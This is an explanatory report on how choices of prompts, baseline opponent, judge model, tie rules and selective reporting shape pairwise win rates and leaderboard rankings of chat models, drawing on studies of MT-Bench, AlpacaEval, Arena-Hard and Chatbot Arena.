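# Researcher degrees of freedom in pairwise win-rate comparisons of chat models

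## What is a pairwise win rate, and which choices go into it?

A pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons that one chat model (a language model built for conversation) wins against another. In each comparison, or battle, both models answer the same prompt and a judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better answer. Developers and researchers rely on win rates because most requests to chat models, such as planning a trip or tidying a paragraph, have no single correct answer. Getting many people to choose between two answers is also easier than getting them all to score answers on the same scale.

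A win rate depends both on the two models and on choices made by whoever ran the comparison. That person chose the prompts, the opponent and the judge, and decided how to count ties and which results to publish. Social scientists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom, meaning defensible choices in collecting, analysing or reporting data that can change the result.

### From one prompt to a published number

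*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, on 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard v2.0 benchmark. Its procedure for getting from prompts to scores is fairly typical.

Each model had one stored answer per prompt. A third model, GPT-4.1, judged each pair of answers. It received the prompt, both answers and instructions to write its own answer first, then compare the two on helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information. It chose one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. It then judged the same pair again with the answers swapped, to guard against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

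Yorke scored each verdict from −2 to 2, averaged the scores from the two orders, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100. A slight preference for GPT-4.1 mini in one order (+1) and a tie in the other (0) average to +0.5, which becomes 62.5. Across all the prompts, GPT-4.1 mini averaged about 53.5, slightly above the 50 that represents an even match.

Many published win rates use a coarser count:

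win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ battles

Counting a tie as half a win is one convention among several. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate more generally as the judge's expected preference averaged over the prompts, so a judge can return a probability, and a 70% preference counts as 0.7 of a win. Under either definition, a model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 60% against B, then B scores 40% against A.

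Any such percentage comes from a sample of prompts, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different percentage. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For n independent win-or-lose verdicts and a true win rate p, it is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 500 verdicts and p near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a model needs a win rate of roughly 54.4% on 500 prompts before the usual statistical test rules out an even match. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. With 80 prompts the standard error is 5.6 points, and with 805 it is 1.8.

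Ties and half-strength preferences lower the standard error a little because their scores lie closer to the middle than those of outright wins and losses. It is easy to understate the standard error by counting verdicts instead of prompts. Judging 500 prompts in both orders produces 1,000 verdicts, and using 1,000 in the formula gives 1.6 points instead of 2.2. The smaller figure is wrong because the two verdicts on each pair of answers are not independent.

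The bigger limitation is that the formula accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling prompts, not for how the result might have changed with a different judge or opponent.

### Four instruments

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced **MT-Bench**, a set of 80 two-turn questions written by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay and maths. The second turn builds on the first. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A model judge can grade single answers or compare two. In the pairwise version, Zheng and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted a win only if it preferred the same answer both times. They treated differing verdicts as a tie.

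**AlpacaEval** has 805 fixed instructions. The 2024 version compares every candidate with the same baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and also uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled version, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been the same length.

Li, Chiang and colleagues introduced **Arena-Hard** in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). They started with 200,000 prompts that the public had typed into Chatbot Arena, had a language model rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. A model judge compares each candidate's answers with those of a fixed baseline (an early GPT-4 in the original version, o3-mini in Yorke's comparison), showing each pair in both orders. Li and colleagues estimate that this costs about $20 per model, which helps explain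 why model judges are appealing.

**Chatbot Arena** uses human votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Chatbot Arena* as a free website where a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before choosing a winner, "tie" or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. LMSYS, a university research group, built it in 2023 and moved it to its own site in 2024, according to the group's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users by its own count.

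### From many opponents to one rating

Win rates against a fixed baseline are easy to compare because every candidate has the same opponent. In a crowd arena, each model has a different mix of opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that averaging a model's wins is then misleading, because a win over a weak model counts as much as a win over a strong one.

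The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns many pairwise verdicts into one strength rating per competitor. On the scale that arena leaderboards borrowed from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the difference between them matters. Fitting the model means finding the set of ratings under which the recorded verdicts would have been most probable.

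Suppose model A wins 64% of its battles against a rival rated 1000, while model B wins 50% against a rival rated 1200. A has the higher raw win rate, but the Elo formula gives A a rating of 1100 and B a rating of 1200, so B should win about 64% of the battles between them.

A rating gap can look large even when the win rate it implies is close to 50%. A gap of 10 points means a win rate of about 51.4%, 50 points about 57%, 100 points about 64% and 200 points about 76%. On the leaderboard in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4-Turbo was rated 1217 and the older GPT-4-0613 was rated 1153, which implies that the newer model would win 59% of their battles. Tulu-2-DPO-70B ranked one place above Yi-34B-Chat with a three-point lead, which implies a win rate of 50.4%. Even a 10-point gap takes roughly 4,600 direct battles to distinguish from no gap.

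Technical papers, including the one by Chiang and colleagues, usually write the formula above with the constant *e* in place of 10 and without the 400. The curve is the same, but one unit on that scale equals about 174 rating points. Arena says it converts strengths to chess-like numbers by multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, a "purely cosmetic transformation". That reproduces the formula above only if the strengths are already in powers of ten. Anyone who multiplies the natural-log version by 400 gets a scale where a 100-point lead means a 56% win rate, not 64%.

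The rating model also depends on three assumptions listed by Singh and colleagues: the battles are an unbiased sample, strength is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C), and a chain of battles connects every chat model to every other. Whoever runs the arena decides which models meet and how often, so the ratings still depend on those choices.

### The choices, in order

The table follows the order in which someone running a comparison has to decide.

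| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Questions written by hand (MT-Bench) | Filtered requests from real users (Arena-Hard) |
| Opponent | One fixed baseline model (AlpacaEval) | Whichever rival the site draws (Chatbot Arena) |
| Judge | Human voters | A language model with written criteria |
| Answer order | Random order, one verdict | Both orders, two verdicts |
| Length adjustment | None | Estimate the result at equal length |
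| Tie rule | A tie is half a win | Leave ties out |
| What to publish | Every comparison run | Only those for the released model |

None of these options is clearly a mistake, and well-known benchmarks use most of them. Even researchers from the same circle have treated ties differently. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss when it computes ratings, while Zheng and colleagues leave ties out when they chart how often each model wins under different judges.

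The judge row covers more unstated choices than any other. Choosing a model judge means choosing a judge setup, which is the model together with its instructions, criteria, output format and settings. Yorke combined three yes-or-no decisions about the instructions alone to get eight plausible setups. Yorke notes that many such choices are defensible but that authors do not always report them fully.

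Unlike the other choices, the one in the last row is made after the results are in. For example, a developer can test several unreleased versions of a model in an arena and publish only the best score, a practice that Singh and colleagues documented.

A standard benchmark fixes some of these choices. A developer who runs Arena-Hard as distributed has little left to decide about prompts, opponent or answer order, but still chooses whether to report Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval, and whether to disclose a poor result on the other.

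### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, set out to show how easily ordinary practice can produce a false result. They had students listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, then asked for their dates of birth. The Beatles listeners turned out to be nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. By convention, anything below 0.05 counts as significant.)

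The data were real and the statistics were standard, but the short write-up mentioned only 20 of the 34 students and left out a third song and several other questions. The team had also checked the results after roughly every ten participants without setting a stopping point, and had adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments on random numbers, so every significant finding was false. A single test with no flexibility in the analysis gives a false positive 5% of the time. Allowing one kind of flexibility, such as a second outcome measure or the option to drop one of three conditions, raised the rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%. Allowing four kinds at once raised it to 60.7%.

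Their explanation was that researchers want a finding and, because the right choice is often unclear, tend to settle on whichever defensible option gives them one. They did not blame dishonesty. A developer comparing its own model with a competitor's is in much the same position because it has a product to sell.

Most researchers who hear this criticism reply that they ran only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) were willing to believe them, but argued that the choice of that analysis may still depend on the data. If different data would have led the same sensible researcher to a different test, the 5% error rate no longer holds, even though nobody tried several tests and kept the best. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing", "p-hacking" and even "researcher degrees of freedom", because people who know they did not fish conclude that they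 have nothing to worry about.

For example, a team might skim its early verdicts, notice that the judge keeps favouring the opponent's longer answers, and decide to publish a length-adjusted win rate. That decision is reasonable, but if the team's own model had written the longer answers, the raw win rate might have seemed just as reasonable, and the team might never have considered an adjustment. In both cases the team computes only one win rate, and its choice of which one to compute favours its own model.

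Gelman and Loken note that flexibility matters much less when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are clean. If a model wins 80% of 500 battles, the tie rule does not explain its lead. The danger is in close contests, which are common on leaderboards. When Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models on Arena-Hard, several of its neighbours were within about two points of one another.

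Language models also make the flexibility easier to use, because a researcher can reword a model judge's instructions and run it again the same afternoon, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit more students for another try. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, add that readers cannot see the discarded attempts. Repeating the published setup may well give the published result, because the researcher picked the setup for that result.

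### Thirty-two analyses of one comparison

Suppose a developer compares its new model with a rival that is exactly as good. It faces five yes-or-no choices:

- use all the prompts, or only the hard ones
- use one judge model, or another
- judge each pair once in random order, or in both orders
- adjust for length, or not
- count ties as half a win, or drop them

Five such two-option choices give 32 possible analyses, each with its own win rate and its own test of whether that rate differs from 50%.

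The test is two-sided at the usual 5% level, so half of the false positives favour the rival, and each analysis has a 2.5% chance of favouring the developer by luck. If the 32 analyses were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.975³², or about 56%. With 500 prompts, that analysis would show a win rate of at least 54.4%, which would look credible in a launch announcement.

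The true figure is lower because real analyses are not independent. All 32 draw on the same prompts, and the hard prompts are a subset of the full set. The choice between halving ties and dropping them barely creates a new test. Both rules always put the same model ahead, because both depend on whether wins outnumber losses, and the two significance tests nearly always agree. Without that choice, 16 analyses remain, and the chance would be about 33% even if they were fully independent.

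Three independent tests would produce at least one false positive 14.3% of the time. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, three tests on two correlated measures and the average of the two did so 9.5% of the time. For the developer, the chance is between 2.5%, if all 32 analyses always agreed, and 56%, if they were independent. A reader who sees one published number cannot work out the exact chance, because it depends on how strongly the 32 results are correlated. There could also be more than 32 analyses, since seven choices with three options each would give 2,187.

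The calculation is too generous to the developer because it assumes that every analysis has an expected win rate of 50% and departs from it only by chance. Some choices shift the expected win rate itself. A judge that consistently prefers long answers will favour the wordier of two equally good models on any sample of prompts, and collecting more prompts makes the result look more certain without removing the bias. With 50,000 prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, so a two-point bias in the judge would show up as a lead of nearly nine standard errors.

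## How much do the prompts and the opponent decide who wins?

Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B on coding prompts and 40% on writing prompts. A wins 54% overall if the prompt set is 70% coding and 30% writing, but only 46% if those shares are reversed. Both figures are correct, so whoever chooses the mix of prompts helps decide which model comes out ahead.

### Where the prompts come from

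AlpacaEval's developers took its 805 instructions from the test sets of five earlier projects: Self-Instruct, Open Assistant, Vicuna, Koala and Anthropic's HH-RLHF (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*). These collections date from 2022 and 2023, are mostly in English, and were used to train or test assistants much weaker than today's. The instructions range from looking up facts to writing code, and many are easy for current models.

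Li and colleagues filtered Arena-Hard's prompts for difficulty. The newer v2.0 has 500 hard prompts (software engineering problems, maths questions, logic puzzles) and 250 creative writing prompts, all from Chatbot Arena. Averaging over all 750 gives creative writing a third of the weight. Yorke left the creative prompts out, which is also defensible.

Neither set closely resembles what people ask when nobody filters their requests. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used their employer, the research-recruitment company Prolific, to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who talked to pairs of chat models about anything they liked. About 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, 10.5% were for personal advice, and only 2.4% were for technical help. Paid participants may ask for different things than they would at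 work, but by this measure Arena-Hard gives technical problems far more weight than ordinary users do.

Crowd prompts are also skewed, because they come from whoever visits the site. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the four most common prompt languages in one public release of Arena votes were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, which puts Polish ahead of Spanish.

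### What happens when only the prompts change

Li and colleagues reported that Arena-Hard's rankings matched human votes better than AlpacaEval's, and they credited the prompts. But the judge also chose from five verdicts in Arena-Hard and only two in AlpacaEval, so either the prompts or the verdict options could have explained the result.

To separate them, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, took 18 models that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena and ranked them again automatically, in many different ways. They varied four things:

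- the prompt set (AlpacaEval's or the original Arena-Hard's)
- the judge (12 language models, from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 7B)
- the verdict (a score for each answer, a choice between two answers, or a five-way choice)
- the method for turning verdicts into a ranking (for example, the Bradley–Terry model or simple win rates)

They also tried comparing every pair of models and comparing each model only with an early GPT-4. They then checked each ranking against the one from Arena's human votes in July 2024, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows some of their results for two-way choices between all pairs, with Bradley–Terry ratings.

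| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.66 |

With this method, all 12 judges agreed more closely with human voters on the Arena-Hard prompts. The gain was small for the best judges and large for most of the weaker ones. Gao and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to their claim that Arena-Hard prompts "always" gave higher agreement, mostly where the judge scored answers one at a time. Switching to Arena-Hard lowered Llama 3.1 70B's agreement from 0.88 to 0.72 when it scored answers this way.

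The effect of the prompts also depended on how many options the judge had. With GPT-4o as judge, changing the prompt set raised agreement by 0.06 when there were two options and by 0.26 when there were five. With two options, using Bradley–Terry ratings instead of simple win rates made little difference.

These results support Li and colleagues' explanation, but the comparison favours Arena-Hard because its prompts come from Chatbot Arena, as do the human votes that Gao and colleagues use as the ground truth. Some of the improvement may come from the judge and the voters seeing similar requests. A hospital choosing a model to draft patient letters has no particular reason to want a ranking that matches Arena's.

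Two rankings can also agree well overall but less well on similar models. Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs of models with close Arena ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval prompts, tau was about 25 percentage points lower for pairs within roughly 40 rating points of each other, so about 12 more pairs in every 100 were in the wrong order.

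### Rankings by task, language and voter

A model's rank can also change with the type of prompt within a single prompt set. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, estimated this effect for ten models using Arena votes and the site's category tags. They ranked xAI's Grok-4 last for complex coding and first for creative work, with 95% intervals that contained no other rank. They ranked Alibaba's Qwen-Max second for complex coding and ninth for creative work.

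Most of their other differences were much less certain. On problem-solving prompts, for example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, but the interval for its rank ran from first to eighth. The coding and creative results also depend partly on the statistical model's assumption that the effects of several tags add up.

Even so, the estimates show how a filter can unintentionally favour a model. Li and colleagues chose Arena-Hard prompts partly for their specificity. Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked Grok-4 first and Qwen-Max last on prompts whose only tag was specificity, but ranked Qwen-Max first on prompts whose only tag was maths.

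Broad prompt categories help less in separating the very best models. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) covers 3,325 Arena votes among five leading models, none of which consistently beat another within a category.

Language may matter more, although the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate ratings to Arena votes from different languages and language families. Grok-4 was in the top five of 52 models overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Models were also much further apart in the language rankings than in rankings from random groups of votes.

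However, some of these groups had as few as 50 votes, which is too few to rank 52 models, and Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. In the Italian creative writing group, neither of two models had been compared with either of two others, yet the fitted ratings still ranked all four. Even with many votes, the top rank can be fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports a case in which removing two votes changed Chatbot Arena's leader.

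Arena's voters are anonymous, so its public data cannot show how rankings differ by age or politics. Petrova and colleagues recorded their participants' age, politics and ethnicity. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Because participants chose their own topics, some of the difference between age groups may come from what they asked rather than how they judged the answers.

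### Picking the category afterwards

Real differences between categories give developers a good reason to report results by category. They also give them several chances to win by luck.

Suppose two equally good models meet on 500 prompts, 100 in each of five categories. The standard error within a category is 5 points. The largest of five independent results from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so one model's best category should show a win rate of about

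50% + 1.16 × 5 points ≈ 56%

If two equally good models are compared on five independent categories of prompts, each developer can usually announce a category in which its model leads. The chance that a given model has a statistically significant lead in at least one category, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%, compared with 2.5% if its developer had named one category in advance.

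Finer categories make the problem worse. If the developer splits the same 500 prompts into ten categories of 50, the standard error for each category rises to about 7 points and there are more results to choose from. The best category should then show a win rate of about 61%, even with no difference between the models.

One remedy is to require significance at the 1% level instead of 5%. With five categories of 100 prompts each, a category then needs a win rate of about 63% to count. A better remedy is to collect another 100 prompts in the winning category and rerun the comparison on them. A real strength should show up again, but if the lead was luck, the new win rate will average 50%.

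### Good reasons to select prompts

A benchmark meant to separate models has to leave out most easy requests. If both models give the same correct answer to a simple question, the judge can only call a tie or choose roughly at random. Suppose A wins 60% of battles on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones. With 500 hard prompts, its expected lead is about 4.5 standard errors. If half of the 500 prompts are easy, its expected win rate drops to 55% and its expected lead drops to about 2.2 standard errors. A could easily fall short of that lead in any one sample.

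Harder prompts help separate models only up to a point. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, suggest that hard prompts separate models because they produce answers of clearly different quality, which are easier to judge. A prompt that every model fails is as uninformative as one that every model handles well. Brocai and Becker recommend choosing prompts that produce answers of widely varying quality, whether or not those prompts are the hardest.

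A win rate measured on hard prompts doesn't describe everyday use. If A wins 60% of comparisons on hard prompts and 50% on the rest, its win rate is 51% for someone who sends hard prompts a tenth of the time.

Some buyers want a narrow prompt set anyway. An average that includes poetry is a poor guide for a company that needs a model for complex coding. By Avelar Menendez and colleagues' estimates, that company should prefer Qwen-Max to Grok-4. Unlike the developer, the buyer knows which task it cares about before it sees any results, and it does not mind which model wins.

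### The opponent

Any model looks better against a weak opponent, so the choice of baseline model affects the published win rate. It also affects how well the benchmark can tell the other models apart. Two models that are 50 rating points apart should win 50% and 57% of their battles against a baseline as strong as the weaker of the two. Against a baseline 400 points weaker than that, they should win 91% and 93%. The gap shrinks from 7 percentage points to 2, while the standard error falls by only about 40%, so the gap is much harder to detect.

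A more awkward problem arises when the judge's preferences are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen without any carelessness. Imagine a judge who prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria:

- accuracy, on which the order from best to worst is A, B, C
- concision, on which the order is C, A, B
- tone, on which the order is B, C, A

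A then beats B on accuracy and concision, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on concision and tone.

If each of these wins is by 60% to 40% over a whole prompt set, the choice of baseline decides the entire ranking:

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B |

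Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for non-transitive verdicts using 20 models and the AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts broke transitivity on 8.5% of prompts when the three models compared were similar in strength, and on 4.0% when they were far apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, broke transitivity on 21% to 23% of prompts however far apart the models were. Position bias caused part of this, but GPT-4 Turbo still gave some non-transitive verdicts on prompts where the order of the answers made no difference.

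Over the whole prompt set, these inconsistencies mostly averaged out. With GPT-4 Turbo judging each pair in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no complete cycle among the 20 models, though some win rates were still inconsistent with each other. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of their battles against the other, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% of those battles and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%.

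Differences of this size can reorder close models. Xu and colleagues produced 20 rankings by using each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only four models held the same place in every ranking. On average, 61% of models kept their place between any two rankings. Some of this movement would occur even if the verdicts were perfectly transitive, because two equally good models will differ by a point or two against any particular baseline.

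### Many opponents, or a better one

Xu and colleagues propose computing Bradley–Terry ratings from a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other. In the three-model example above, all three would get equal ratings, which seems the fairest result.

In their test, the tournament raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964 and Kendall's tau from 0.821 to 0.863, after adjusting for answer length in both cases. The change in tau means that 13 of the 190 pairs among 20 models were in the wrong order, down from 17. That is a modest gain for ten times as many comparisons. Xu and colleagues also designed a tournament that uses fewer comparisons by matching a new model with opponents near its estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20, each new model needs 5 opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agree with Arena almost as well.

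An evaluator on a fixed budget may do better to spend it on more prompts than on more opponents. Gao and colleagues found that, for the same number of verdicts, results agreed better with human rankings when they used more prompts and made fewer comparisons on each.

A single baseline can work well if it is neither very strong nor very weak. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, using each as the baseline in turn, and checked the results against a full round robin. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking from a mid-strength baseline, Gemma 3 27B, had a Kendall's tau of 0.96 with the round-robin ranking. When the baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, tau was 0.82. Across five judges, agreement with human votes differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines. Changing the judge in the full round robin made a difference of at most 0.18.

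o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts give little information about which of the others is better. Gao and colleagues had seen part of the same pattern, in that most good judges agreed less with human voters when the baseline was stronger.

Strong baselines are nonetheless common. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for Arena-Hard. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise picking a mid-strength model for a leaderboard and replacing it as the field improves. When only three models are being compared, they suggest skipping the outside baseline, since judging all three pairs takes no more comparisons than judging each model against a fourth.

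Even with a good baseline, a benchmark can have too few prompts to distinguish closely matched models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% to 45% difference between two models takes 617 prompts on which the models' results against the baseline differ. Getting that many requires about 1,000 prompts in total with o3-mini, their most informative baseline, and nearly 1,400 with o3, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750.

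### Close and distant pairs

How much an inconsistent verdict damages a ranking depends on how far apart the two models are. The Bradley–Terry model gives each of two almost equal models about a 50% chance of winning, so a reversed verdict barely changes their ratings. When one model is far better, a reversed verdict is strong evidence that the judge made a mistake.

Brocai and Becker tested this idea on 200 school texts, which teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays with human marks. They chose these because the human scores show how far apart any two texts are, which is hard to know for chat models' answers. Six language models judged pairs of texts in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter.

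Judges that were more consistent on distant pairs tended to produce final rankings closer to the human one, with a correlation of 0.90 across 12 combinations of judge and text collection. For close pairs, the correlation was only 0.25. Gemma 3 4B, a small judge, was consistent on 22% of all the school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, yet their rankings were similarly accurate (0.68 and 0.69).

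If the same holds for chat models, a judge that gives many non-transitive verdicts can still separate strong models from weak ones. It is less useful for deciding which model is best, because the leading models tend to be close together. On May 4, 2026, Moondra and colleagues counted only 50 rating points between first and fiftieth place on Arena. They say this gives the top model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, but Arena's rating formula gives about 57%.

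## How much does the result depend on the judge?

Running a model judge a second time can change its verdicts, and so can rewording its instructions or replacing it with another model. Researchers who run each of two judge setups only once can't separate these effects. If two judges disagree on 35% of prompts, part of the disagreement may be each judge's inconsistency with itself. To find out how much, researchers have to run the same setup twice and measure the share of verdicts that differ, which is called test–retest disagreement.

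### Running the same judge again

Yorke measured this dependence with GPT-4.1 as the judge, using the Arena-Hard comparison between GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. Yorke did 17 runs on a single day in October 2026, three with the default instructions and two with each of seven alternative sets. The 500 prompts and both models' answers stayed the same. Yorke also used one fixed version of GPT-4.1 and set its temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero.

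The three default runs gave GPT-4.1 mini similar scores (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5), but the outcomes of individual prompts were less stable. Each outcome was a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a win for o3-mini or a tie, and an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

Reruns changed the outcome most often when the comparison was close. They changed it 43% of the time when a separate run had scored the prompt as an exact tie, but only about 5% of the time at the two widest margins.

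A judge model can give different verdicts on the same comparison even at zero temperature, where it should pick the likeliest next word every time. The usual reason given is that companies process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can slightly alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic. That can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the rest of the judge's explanation may differ. Yorke's reruns measure the variation but don't show its cause.

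Some judges are much more consistent from run to run than others. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at zero temperature on answers from ten chat models. Between two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2% on Arena-Hard and 9.7% on AlpacaEval.

All of these are far below 21.2%. Yorke suggests several reasons for the gap. The two models were closely matched, which produced many close calls. Each outcome also combines two verdicts, one per answer order, and a change in either can change the outcome. A tie in one order plus a slight preference in the other counts as a win, though treating those cases as ties only lowers the figure to 19.3%. The output format may matter most. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict with no explanation, test–retest disagreement fell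 to between 2.0% and 7.0%, perhaps because shorter outputs leave less room for variation.

An evaluator can reduce this noise by asking the judge the same question repeatedly and taking the majority verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, at normal temperature. On average, it took 11 repeats for the majority to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. The pairs were few and chosen to be close, so 11 is a rough guide at best. Repeating the question also shows only which answer that judge tends to prefer.

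### Why the average moves so little

Between Yorke's first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome. Of these, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Suppose each one moved a single step, from a loss to a tie or from a tie to a win, which is worth half a win. Then 49 moves in each direction cancel, and the seven left over add 3.5 wins across 497 prompts, or 0.7 percentage points. If all 105 had moved the same way, the win rate would have changed by 10.6 points. (Yorke's score rose by 1.2 points, because it also counts how strong each preference is.)

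This is about as much cancelling as chance would produce. If every changed prompt is equally likely to move up or down by half a win, the typical difference between two runs, in percentage points, is

50 × √(f ÷ n)

where f is the share of prompts that change and n is the number of prompts. With f = 0.212 and n = 497, that comes to 1.0 point, close to what Yorke saw. With only 80 prompts, it would be 2.6 points.

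A one-point difference can still move a model several places on a leaderboard. Yorke scored the three default runs with Arena-Hard's own method and ranked each against its published results for 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th in the first and third runs and 7th in the second, so a developer that made all three runs could truthfully report 7th place.

By the same formula, a single run typically differs from the judge's long-run average by about 0.7 points, so the best of ten runs should be about 1.1 points above that average. Ten runs would cost around $200, based on Li and colleagues' estimate for Arena-Hard. Publishing only the best run is hard to defend, but a team that reruns only disappointing results gets some of the same benefit without noticing.

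Ayyagari's rankings were steadier, at least with some judges. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the same model came first in all ten runs, and the same models made up the top three and the top five. Lower down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B swapped places in four of the ten. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the top three models on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. The limited number of prompts caused more uncertainty than the variation between runs did. Ayyagari estimated that six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate, and that a perfectly repeatable judge would have left the same number.

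Differences in a judge's verdicts between runs cancel out only in the average. A developer that trains a model on the individual verdicts also trains it on those that would have come out differently in another run.

### Rewording the instructions

Yorke's eight setups combined three changes to the instructions. One told the judge to put accuracy first, one told it to return only the verdict, and one added a sentence describing the task as coding assistance. The table compares each change, made on its own, with the default setup.

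| Change | Effect on score | Outcomes that changed | Excess over test–retest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 0.5 to 1.2 points | 21.2% | – |
| Describe the task as coding | +0.47 points | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 points | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Return only the verdict | −4.09 points | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

To get the last column, Yorke subtracted the average test–retest disagreement of the two setups. For the verdict-only setup, that is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6) ÷ 2 = 28.2.

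Most of the disagreement in the two middle rows would therefore have appeared without any rewording. The coding description was also false for the 247 mathematics prompts, where it had a larger effect. On the coding prompts, Yorke couldn't distinguish its effect from that of a rerun.

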